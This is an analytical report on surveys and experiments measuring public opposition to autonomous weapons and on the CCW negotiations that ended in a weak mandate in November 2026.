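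The guide's security argument is the hardest part of its advice to follow. The guide suggests telling governments that a ban protects their soldiers and civilians by keeping a harmful weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. This works if the enemy has joined the treaty or fears retaliation. Russia has done neither, so the argument is unlikely to persuade Finns or Poles. Campaigners in Finland and Poland would need a different case, for example that mines slow an attacker less than other weapons of the same price, or that farmers would be living with the mines long after a war. They would have to convince generals of the first claim, and retired officers helped to make a similar one in 1996. The second is the argument that won the ban, but people would weigh it against their fear of losing the farm to an invader.

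## What surveys and experiments show about autonomous weapons

Since 2013, polls have found fairly consistently that more people oppose autonomous weapons than support them in almost every country surveyed. Few people have seen such a weapon, so the polls mostly measure how respondents react to a short description of one. Landmines, by contrast, had injured people for decades before pollsters asked the public about a ban. Researchers disagree about how firm the opposition to autonomous weapons is and what would change it.

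### Polls since 2013

Carpenter, the political scientist who studied gatekeepers, put questions about autonomous weapons into a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. YouGov matched the sample to the population on age, race, party and several other characteristics. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter reported that 55 percent opposed the weapons, including nearly 40 percent who were strongly opposed, while 26 percent favored them and 18 percent were not sure. On a second question, 53 percent supported the new campaign for a ban.

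Critics had accused campaigners of frightening people with the phrase "killer robots." Carpenter tested this by using the phrase in some versions of the questions and "fully autonomous weapons" in others. The label made no significant difference, and she concluded that people found the idea itself frightening. She also reported that active-duty troops opposed the weapons most, but this finding is less reliable because a sample of 1,000 that mirrors the population can include only a handful of such troops.

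The most quoted international figures come from the market research company Ipsos, which has asked about autonomous weapons in three online surveys. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the last two.

| Survey | Countries | Opposed | In favor | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| December 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| December 2020 | 28 | 62% | 21% | 17% |

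The 2018 question appears in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019). Ipsos first told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of autonomous weapons. It then explained that these weapons, unlike present-day drones, would select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how respondents felt about their use in war. The description is clear, but mentioning the UN review may have hinted that something was wrong with the weapons.

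Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign, saw the rise in opposition from 56 to 61 percent as a sign that public sentiment was hardening. The 2018 survey added Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands, but this does not explain the rise, because the other 23 countries also average 61 percent. Ipsos had also slightly reworded the question, which might explain it. Some national results changed more than opinion is likely to change in two years. Opposition rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia. Ipsos interviewed only 500 to 1,000 people in each country, and estimates the uncertainty at plus or minus 5 to 6.5 points after allowing for weighting.

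The result for 2020 was almost the same, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021). Only 18 of the 28 national samples represented the general population. In the other ten countries, respondents were richer and better connected to the internet than most people in their country. The 2018 survey also left out everyone over 64, which probably lowered the measured level of opposition, since opposition rose with age.

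In 2018 majorities opposed the weapons in 22 of the 26 countries. (Human Rights Watch's text gives 20, but its country figures show 22.) The exceptions were Japan, Brazil, Israel and India. India was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents, by 50 to 37 percent. Support was 14 percent in both Japan and Germany, but far more people in Japan had no opinion. Majorities opposed the weapons in Russia (59 percent), Britain (54 percent) and the United States (52 percent), whose governments were resisting a ban. As with landmines, poll majorities were a poor guide to these governments' positions.

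### What recent American polls asked

Four American surveys between April 2025 and March 2026 produced very different majorities, mainly because they asked about different things.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. Forty-eight percent opposed the development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons by the United States, and 39 percent supported it (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). When respondents were asked to suppose that other nations were developing these weapons first, 53 percent were in favor and 32 percent were against. The share in strong support roughly doubled, to 25 percent (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025).

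The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefs respondents on a proposal and shows them arguments for and against it, checked by experts from both sides, before asking their opinion. In summer 2025 it surveyed 1,202 adults this way about a ban on autonomous weapons. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against a ban convincing, including the argument that enemies could gain an upper hand, while between 74 and 81 percent found the arguments for a ban convincing. In the end, 74 percent wanted the United States to work toward a treaty (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Republicans and Democrats hardly differed. Overall support was down from 81 percent in March 2024.

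The polling company Morning Consult carried out the two latest surveys. The first was for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 49 percent of respondents would research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them and 21 percent would deploy them. The second was for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants limits on such weapons and published the full questions in its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). This survey came out during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance (Rocco, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

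| Survey | Adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, spring 2025 | 3,128 | US development of the weapons | 39% for, 48% against |
| Same survey | 3,128 | US development if other nations go first | 53% for, 32% against |
| Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025 | 1,202 | Treaty banning development, with an agency to enforce it | 74% for the treaty |
| ITIF, February 2026 | 1,976 | Research and deployment | 21% for deployment, 49% for research only |
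| Americans for Responsible Innovation, March 2026 | 2,200 | Ever letting AI weapons decide alone to kill | 29% for, 57% against |

The Gallup and Maryland results are compatible, because a treaty would stop rivals from building autonomous weapons, whereas Gallup's second question assumed that rivals were already building them. Many Americans apparently would prefer that nobody had these weapons but would want them if other countries did.

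The 74 percent figure may still overstate support for a realistic treaty. Respondents were also considering several other proposals to regulate AI, which may have made them more inclined to favor regulation. The treaty they evaluated also included an international agency to enforce it, which the landmine and cluster munitions treaties lack.

Smaller changes in wording can also matter, as the March 2026 poll shows. When asked whether decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment," 75 percent of respondents agreed. When asked next whether AI weapons should ever decide on their own to take a life, only 57 percent disagreed. At least 4 percent of the sample must have agreed with both statements. People tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, so the 75 percent figure, which the sponsor put in its headline, is probably too high and the 57 percent figure too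 low.

### The Martens clause and the public conscience

Opponents of autonomous weapons also have a legal reason to cite polls. Under the Martens clause, part of the Hague Conventions on the laws of war since 1899, people in situations the drafters did not foresee remain protected by "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience" (translation from openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*). A 1977 treaty repeats the idea with the phrase "dictates of public conscience," which advocates of the blinding laser ban also used. Human Rights Watch invoked the clause against autonomous weapons in its 2012 report.

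Some lawyers read the clause narrowly, as a reminder to armies that general principles of law still apply where no treaty does. Others think it can make a weapon unlawful simply because the weapon offends the public conscience. The clause does not specify whose conscience counts or how anyone should determine what it requires.

At the Geneva talks in 2014, opponents of a ban argued that public opinion was too fickle, divided and easily manipulated to serve as a standard. Carpenter, who spoke at an event during the talks, replied that researchers could measure the public conscience if they also asked people for their reasons. She had done this in her 2013 survey and described the answers for Good Authority. Respondents who opposed the weapons most often wrote about humanity, moral conscience and civilians. Those who supported them mostly wanted to protect American troops, and very few suggested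 that machines might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers.

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, challenged the claim that opposition was widespread. He asked a version of Carpenter's question without context and found 48 percent opposed and 38 percent in favor. Other respondents first read that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more necessary. He concluded that opposition depended on context and that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the Martens clause.

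Carpenter replied in another post on Duck of Minerva that leading questions can produce almost any result. She wrote that Horowitz had tested the weapons' possible benefits but no scenario in which they malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. Her deeper objection was that a conscience is supposed to restrain people when breaking a rule would be useful. If people accept a weapon more readily after being told it is useful, she argued, the survey measures how far they will depart from their moral views. She compared this with polls that ask about torturing a terrorist to stop a ticking bomb.

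She also pointed out that 50 percent of Horowitz's respondents remained strongly opposed even after reading the favorable scenarios. That figure is puzzling because only 48 percent opposed the weapons to any degree when they read no scenario.

Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had left out scenarios in which autonomous weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons, and he wanted to see how far that opposition went. He also doubted that answers given without context were more genuine. Autonomous weapons were "not a hot button issue," he said, so many of the answers might be what political scientists call non-attitudes, opinions that people form on the spot because an interviewer asks. In real politics, governments and campaigners would supply the context. In a longer version of the reply on Duck of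 Minerva (2016), he added that a question about autonomous weapons mixes views on autonomy with views on weapons, since a pacifist will oppose weapons whether or not they are autonomous.

Carpenter has the better argument about conscience. A person who would use a weapon to save soldiers may still think using it is wrong, and the favorable scenarios removed the objections that mattered most to her respondents. But Horowitz is right that many first reactions are not well thought out. One undecided person in Carpenter's survey wrote, "It sounds like something I would oppose." Carpenter counted such answers as leaning toward caution, but the people who gave them were also still forming an opinion as they answered.

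Neither survey could settle the legal question, because both sampled only Americans and the clause refers to humanity in general. Even after a worldwide poll, lawyers would still have to decide how large and lasting a majority must be. Polls can at most show that many people hold the view that campaigners attribute to the public conscience.

### Accidents, responsibility and dignity

In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka separated views on autonomy from views on weapons. In June 2022, they asked 999 American adults to choose between two armed drones that differed only in whether a human pilot or a computer program chose the target. The respondents read about a UN-approved operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria, in which a commander wanted to use one of the drones to strike a suspected training camp in a village. Both drones kept the UN troops out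 of danger.

The researchers randomly divided the respondents into five groups. The control group learned only that either drone might hit civilians by mistake. Three groups also read how the two drones compared on that risk, according to data from earlier operations. The last group read that the risk was equal and that officers would answer for unlawful deaths.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* compares the first four groups by their odds of choosing the autonomous drone, meaning the share who chose it divided by the share who did not. In the table below, only the 7 percent is a published share. The other percentages are approximate and calculated from the odds.

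| Information about the risk to civilians | Odds compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 times | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 times | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 times, possibly by chance | about 66% |

Support for autonomous weapons rose from a tiny minority of respondents to a majority when the weapons had a modest safety advantage. Making that advantage much larger persuaded hardly anyone else, so about a third seem to have wanted a human pilot even if more civilians died.

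Beliefs about accidents explain part of the initial aversion. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents who read no risk figures guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 percent of the time and the piloted drone about 37 percent. But even people who thought the risks were equal tended to prefer the piloted drone.

Telling respondents that officers would be accountable made no significant difference. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent did think it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than others to choose it. Few respondents in the main experiment mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. The promise of accountable officers may also have been too weak, since respondents were not told how an officer could answer for a program's decision.

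The evidence on human dignity is more ambiguous. Many critics argue that a machine treats its victims as objects because it cannot understand what killing means. A month after the experiment, the researchers asked 836 of the participants whether even terrorists deserved dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution device would violate prisoners' dignity. Those who scored higher on these questions were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. This is partly because the questions overlap with the choice itself, since anyone who thinks that only humans should kill humans has already rejected the weapon. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, although 41 percent thought that being killed by the program was less ethical.

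These results give reason to doubt how firmly people hold the moral objection they reported to Ipsos. Among opponents in the 2018 survey, 66 percent said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, while only 45 percent were concerned about technical failures. Respondents could pick several reasons from a list, and choosing a moral principle is easy when it requires no sacrifice. In the drone experiment, many respondents abandoned the principle when keeping it meant accepting more civilian deaths.

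Choosing between two drones is different from supporting autonomous weapons. Participants in the experiment had no option to cancel the strike, and nobody asked them about a ban. A person could prefer the safer drone in Nigeria and still want a treaty, perhaps because dictators would use the same technology.

### Other countries and the fear of falling behind

Most experiments have tested only Americans, often with scenarios about terrorists, whom respondents may feel less reluctant to kill. In a 2026 experiment, *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues addressed both limitations. They compared opinion in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and told some respondents that the enemy was a terrorist group and others that it was an aggressive state. They also varied the information about targeting risks. They registered their design in advance, which makes it harder to pick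 out convenient results afterward.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to the risks. The enemy's identity had no significant effect, so the earlier American results probably did not depend on the choice of Boko Haram as the target.

Respondents in China were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries. In the 2018 Ipsos survey, however, support was slightly higher in Brazil (36 percent) than in China (32 percent), and much lower in Germany (14 percent). National levels of support seem to depend a good deal on the survey, but the reaction to information about risk looks more stable.

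Knowing that other countries are building the weapons also raises support. Support rose 14 points in Gallup's survey and by almost the same amount in the 2018 survey that Horowitz and colleagues cite. *AI on the Battlefield?* tested this more carefully in an experiment on 2,500 Americans, some of whom read that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. Reading this raised support whether those countries were rivals or allies.

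The result for allies is surprising if fear is the only cause, since Americans have no reason to expect an ally to attack. News that friendly countries are building a weapon may make it seem more normal, or make people worry about falling behind. The study interprets its results as evidence that security concerns can override opposition to a taboo weapon, but this interpretation fits the result for rivals better than the result for allies.

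Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. This is consistent with the Gallup and Maryland polls, in which Americans wanted both to match their rivals and to have a treaty. A government could cite the public's wish to keep up as a reason to build autonomous weapons, but would have less basis for claiming that the public rejects negotiations.

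### Who might change their mind

In the experiments, some opponents change their minds when the facts favor the weapon, while others do not. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, propose that the difference depends on two aspects of people's reasoning. One is moral conviction, meaning that a person sees the issue as a matter of right and wrong more than as a preference or a practical calculation. The other is whether the person cares about the nature of the weapon itself or about the results of using it.

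Together these give four kinds of reasoning. An earlier draft, *Morally Opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020), named them moral instinct, moral outcome, operational outcome and technology skepticism. It derived them from slightly different dimensions, effectiveness and morality, so the arrangement below is approximate. The statements are invented examples.

| | Concern with what the weapon is | Concern with what the weapon does |
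|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | Moral instinct: "A machine must never decide to kill a person." | Moral outcome: "It is wrong to use a weapon that kills more civilians." |
| No moral conviction | Technology skepticism: "I don't trust computers with this." | Operational outcome: "I would support it if it helped our army." |

Moral conviction should make an opinion more stable because people do not readily trade a matter of right and wrong against convenience or cost. Hearing a general praise a weapon's speed, for example, gives them no reason to reconsider. But people who sincerely oppose autonomous weapons in order to protect civilians could still change their minds if they learned that the weapons protect civilians better, whereas no test result can answer an objection based on moral instinct.

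Horowitz and Maxey checked the categories in two waves of a large American election survey. They found that moral conviction was common but opponents reasoned in different ways. Some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. In the drone experiment, too, a lower risk to civilians won over many people, while others kept choosing the human pilot. This matters for campaigners, who risk losing supporters if they argue only that the weapons make mistakes. Rosendorf and colleagues recommend combining that argument with moral ones for the same reason.

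The stability of people's views is harder to demonstrate than their moral conviction. A firm test would require interviewing the same people again after several years of news about the weapons. Horowitz and colleagues found that Americans who knew more about AI were no more favorable to its use in weapons, which is an indirect sign of stability.

Some beliefs about autonomous weapons may come from films, since hardly anyone has data on how often these weapons hit the wrong target. In a survey experiment described on Good Authority, Young and Carpenter (2018) tested the influence of science fiction, including whether stories about murderous robots had prepared the public for the campaign's message. Their results were mixed. People's science fiction viewing predicted their attitudes, but fans may differ from others in age, education or interest in technology. Together with the earlier test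 of the "killer robots" label, the results give little reason to think that films or slogans created most of the opposition.

### Attention and willingness to act

Almost all of these studies measure which side people take and how easily they change sides. Few measure how much people care about the issue compared with other issues, or whether they would do anything about it. Research on AI in general has a similar emphasis. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of attitudes to AI, nearly 60 percent of which used surveys. It lists the main concepts as perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance (meaning willingness to use AI) and trust. None of these refers to an issue's political importance or to public action on it.

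Some surveys come closer to measuring salience. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked Americans how likely various AI problems were to affect people and how important it was to manage them. Respondents thought autonomous weapons were 7.6 percentage points more likely to affect people around the world than people in the United States, the largest such difference in the survey. This may partly explain the low salience in America, since people tend to pay less attention to dangers they expect to fall on others. Distance also seems to have kept drone strikes from becoming a major issue in the countries that opposed them.

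The February 2026 poll asked how concerned people were about different uses of AI. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports the most concern about misinformation, with 56 percent very concerned, and less about weapons that fire without human involvement. But everyone surveyed had just heard the weapons mentioned, so the answers do not show how many people would have raised the subject themselves.

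In the March 2026 poll, 14 percent of respondents were not sure whether decisions about lethal force should involve human judgment, while 31 percent were not sure what the government should do about a company that refuses to let it use AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Many people seem to have a view on the principle without having thought about policy, which makes them unlikely to write to a legislator about it.

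In Carpenter's survey, opposition was stronger among people with more education and more interest in the news, who are also more likely to vote and to contact politicians. This is encouraging for campaigners, because a minister might hear more opposition than the 55 percent suggests. But the survey did not ask whether these people had signed a petition or would sign one, and the 53 percent who supported the ban campaign only had to choose an answer.

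Public opinion and public attention can also respond to different things. The phrase "killer robots" did not change what Carpenter's respondents thought of the weapons, but Carpenter observed that it seemed to affect media coverage of the campaign. A survey experiment that measured only approval would find that the phrase had no effect, although it may have helped more people hear about the issue.

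Researchers could measure willingness to act with fairly simple additions to their surveys. They could let respondents give part of their payment to a campaign for or against a ban, or offer to send a message to their representative. They could also describe two election candidates who disagree about autonomous weapons, taxes and health care, and measure how much the weapons issue affects respondents' votes. This last test would be the most useful to a government, because it would show how many votes a politician could lose by ignoring the majority.

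## What campaigning has achieved in the autonomous weapons talks

The campaign against autonomous weapons helped bring the subject to the UN within about a year, and most governments now say they want to negotiate rules. The campaign has not produced a treaty. At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, governments agreed to write a text but left open whether it will be binding.

### The campaign since 2013

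Academics gave the first warnings about autonomous weapons, and some of them formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, after Human Rights Watch took up the issue, and CCW members held their first expert meeting on it in May 2014. According to Rosert and Sauer, governments agree almost unanimously that the campaign put autonomous weapons on the UN's arms control agenda. Governments have little reason to overstate their critics' influence, so this is good evidence of an early success.

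By May 2020 the coalition had 160 member organizations in 66 countries. It was in more countries than the landmine campaign had been in 1997, but had less than a sixth as many members. It aimed much of its work at diplomats. Campaigners with experience from the landmine and cluster munition treaties organized events in Geneva and New York and gave delegates reports, expert panels and answers to common questions.

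Scientists generated much of the wider publicity. In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The letter called the weapons the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. In November 2017 diplomats in Geneva watched *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down politicians and students. Millions of people later saw it online.

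Mass action has been more limited. Campaigners demonstrated in front of the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin in March 2019, and Stop Killer Robots asks visitors to its website to sign a petition and contact their politicians. There is no good measure of whether the letter, the film or the petition changed any government's position.

### More supporters and firmer opponents

According to Rosert and Sauer, 30 CCW members wanted in May 2020 to start negotiating a treaty that would require meaningful human control, in which a person understands, supervises and answers for each use of force. By the middle of the November 2026 conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favor of a binding treaty.

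The growth from 30 supporting states in 2020 to 98 is real but probably smaller than it looks. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, had said by 2020 that new international law was needed, so many of the later supporters were already sympathetic. The 98 may also include some states that are only open to negotiations. The clearest change is in Europe. Austria was the only European Union member among the original 30, but by 2026 Belgium and Ireland had joined it in leading the effort. Ninety-eight states are about half the UN's membership, well above the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to start spreading largely on its own.

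Votes at the UN General Assembly show even broader support. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. On October 29, 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument." Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war and favors a treaty, reported the vote in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

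The size of the majority has hardly changed since 2024, but governments are voting for more than they did in 2023, when they mainly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. The opposition has also become more powerful, because the United States, which did not oppose either of the first two resolutions, voted against the latest one in October 2026, together with Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. American polls showed no comparable turn in favor of the weapons.

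Voting for such a resolution commits a government to little, because the resolution is not binding and the "instrument" it mentions could be a set of voluntary guidelines. This helps explain why 163 states voted for it when the campaign counted only 98 in favor of a binding treaty.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons has met since 2017. The Sixth Review Conference, in 2021, achieved little more than an agreement to keep talking. In 2023 the members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature," according to a conference paper (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted these elements by consensus on September 4, 2026.

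The fullest description of the talks is in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The experts described an autonomous weapon as a combination of a weapon and technological components that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. They excluded systems where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

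The elements also include measures for obeying the laws of war. States should use autonomous weapons only under a responsible human chain of command. They should limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation as appropriate, and make it possible to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should guard against biased data and against operators trusting a machine's judgment too much. People cannot transfer to a machine their responsibility for how they use the weapons.

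The ICRC objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict. It wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behavior users cannot predict. It said the second ban had broad support in the group but was missing from the final text.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Governments arrived in Geneva with incompatible proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. As Løvold noted in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), their proposal listed no specific prohibitions. Governments could therefore support it without first agreeing on what to ban. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable. The United States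 wanted voluntary guidance and much more time.

| Proposal or decision | Result of the work | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

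On the first day of the conference, November 16, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reported that diplomats had expected Russia to object to the usual practice of letting observer organizations such as the European Union speak. The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they went on talking.

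Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how it then lost almost everything that made it a treaty mandate. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed all its main parts as disputed. On Friday, "protocol" became "framework protocol," a term hardly anyone could explain, and after further changes overnight it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements."

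At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still called for the group to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate," and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The talks were closed, so these details depend on what delegates told Løvold.

The mandate the members adopted directs the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument." According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument should specify which principles and requirements of the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states can implement them. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In 2028, it must report to the members and recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether they should adopt it as a binding protocol.

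The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the result "a significant step forward." In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) reposted a much less enthusiastic news report beside the ministry's statement. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement."

The ministry is right that the mandate goes further than the previous one. Since 2023 the experts had been collecting elements of a possible text, and now they must write it. But the step is small because the group works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block both the wording and any recommendation to make it binding. Even if the group recommends a protocol, the members would still have to adopt it by consensus.

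Stop Killer Robots had said in advance that states should reject a mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources." The 98 states on its list did not reject it. They apparently preferred a weak process to none, and few of their voters were likely to blame them.

### Where the main governments stand

The United States argued in a November 4 paper that voluntary guidance would be easier to update as technology changes and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The mandate it proposed would have lasted until the next review conference, in 2031.

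Russia holds that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that Russia cited its own 2024 working paper, in which it argued that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. Delegates said informally that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. If that is true, no wording that included "negotiate" could have succeeded that night.

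Israel voted against the October resolution and has long argued in Geneva that autonomy could make attacks more accurate. China abstained. Since 2018 its diplomats have made statements that some observers read as support for a ban on using autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Such a ban would allow China to keep building them in case other countries did too.

Ukraine did not join the five states that voted against the October resolution. Its army still has a strong interest in autonomous drones, because Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and software that can finish the attack without the pilot makes jamming less effective. The seven states leading the effort for a treaty face no comparable threat at their borders.

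### Rosert and Sauer's comparison in light of later events

In 2020, Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines and blinding lasers. They concluded that it relied too much on methods that had worked for very different weapons. Several of the differences they identified remain, although armies have since begun to use autonomous functions in battle.

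One difference was the lack of typical victims or injuries, and using the weapons in war has not changed that. Investigators may be unable to tell from a drone's wreckage alone whether a pilot or the software picked the target. They might need the software's records, which the attacker controls.

Rosert and Sauer also thought that the phrase "killer robots" both helped and hurt the campaign. It attracted journalists, who often illustrated their articles with the Terminator, but it made the weapons sound like science fiction, which let opponents of a ban dismiss the talks as premature. This is now less of a problem. In November 2026 the United States and Russia mostly argued that new law was unnecessary, not that the weapons were imaginary. But campaigners have gained less from this change than they might have hoped, because a weapon that armies already use also has more defenders.

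Autonomous weapons also remain hard to define, because autonomy is a function that may be active for only part of a mission. The experts' description of September 2026 shows that governments can agree on wording for such a function, but they avoided the harder question of which uses to forbid.

Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes to campaigners' strategy. They thought campaigners should emphasize human dignity more than the danger to civilians, because better technology could reduce that danger. They also wanted campaigners to ask for a requirement of human control instead of a ban, and to challenge the CCW's custom of deciding by consensus rather than leave the forum.

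Governments have moved some way toward the second recommendation, since most of the September elements are duties to limit and supervise the weapons. But asking for duties did not win over the opponents, who resisted binding rules of any kind. This suggests that a better-designed demand would not have been enough.

The third recommendation remains untested. United Nations records from the Second Review Conference in 2001 include a proposed statement that members had worked by consensus and had never voted on a decision. The statement does not forbid a vote, but in 2026 the members could not agree on rules of procedure, so anyone who asked for a vote would first have faced a dispute about whether one was possible.

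### Why there is still no treaty

The immediate reason the CCW is not negotiating a protocol is its custom of deciding by consensus. A clear majority wanted to start negotiations, and the text became weaker each time supporters tried to satisfy Russia and the United States. A majority vote would probably have produced a mandate to negotiate. But the custom explains only the failure in Geneva, because supporters of the landmine and cluster munition treaties faced the same obstacle and responded by negotiating elsewhere.

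Military usefulness helps explain why the United States, Russia and Israel used the veto. All three have advanced weapons industries and expect to benefit from autonomy, and the war in Ukraine has given armies more reason to want it. More public attention would hardly have changed Russia's position. It might have mattered more in the United States, where the government faced no visible consequences for opposing a treaty against the wishes of most poll respondents.

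This explanation works less well for the states that support a treaty. Most are unlikely to be able to build advanced autonomous weapons soon, and they could agree to a ban among themselves, as other states did with landmines. For them, weak mobilization may matter more. A separate conference needs a government that will spend money, annoy its allies and stay committed for years, and a minister is more likely to take this on if voters or a strong domestic campaign will reward it. The evidence is mostly indirect, since nobody has studied whether potential hosts considered a conference and decided against it.

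The weapons' usefulness and the need for consensus together explain the outcome in Geneva well, but weak mobilization better explains why nobody has yet organized an alternative.

### Why supporters have stayed in Geneva

Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed review conference. Campaigners on autonomous weapons have been through three, in 2016, 2021 and 2026. After the 2021 conference, Carpenter argued in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* that the disappointing result would help them. In her view, they had never expected to persuade the states with a veto, and had used the CCW to meet sympathetic diplomats, learn the other side's arguments and build a coalition. She thought its failure would justify moving to another forum.

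Carpenter predicted that governments would next meet on a treaty somewhere other than Geneva, but the talks stayed in Geneva apart from brief consultations in New York in May 2025. She also wrote that separate negotiations lacked a government with the commitment and money to host them, and suggested New Zealand, Austria and Germany as candidates. Austria held a large international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, but to discuss the subject, not to negotiate a treaty. New Zealand and Austria were among the seven states of 2026, but they proposed a protocol within the CCW. No government has yet started separate treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, as Canada did on landmines and Norway did on cluster munitions.

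Carpenter gave several reasons for the delay. The pandemic kept campaigners and diplomats from meeting informally, the harm was still speculative, and activists disagreed about whether to ban all autonomous weapons or only those that target people. The pandemic no longer explains the delay, and the harm is now less speculative. The disagreement about scope matters more outside the CCW, where supporters could no longer blame Russia for the lack of an agreed text.

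Many governments also want the major military powers to take part. Japan said in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement, but it preferred effective rules to legally binding ones and wanted all states with advanced technology in the talks. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan but not its neighbors. This objection is stronger than it was for landmines, because a country that gives up mines on its own still protects its farmers, while giving up autonomous weapons on its own may only make it easier to attack.

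The CCW's slow progress has probably also helped keep supporters there. The 2023 mandate gave them a reason to wait until 2026, and the new one gives them a reason to wait until 2028. By then the campaign will be fifteen years old, whereas the landmine campaign took about five years from launch to a signed treaty.

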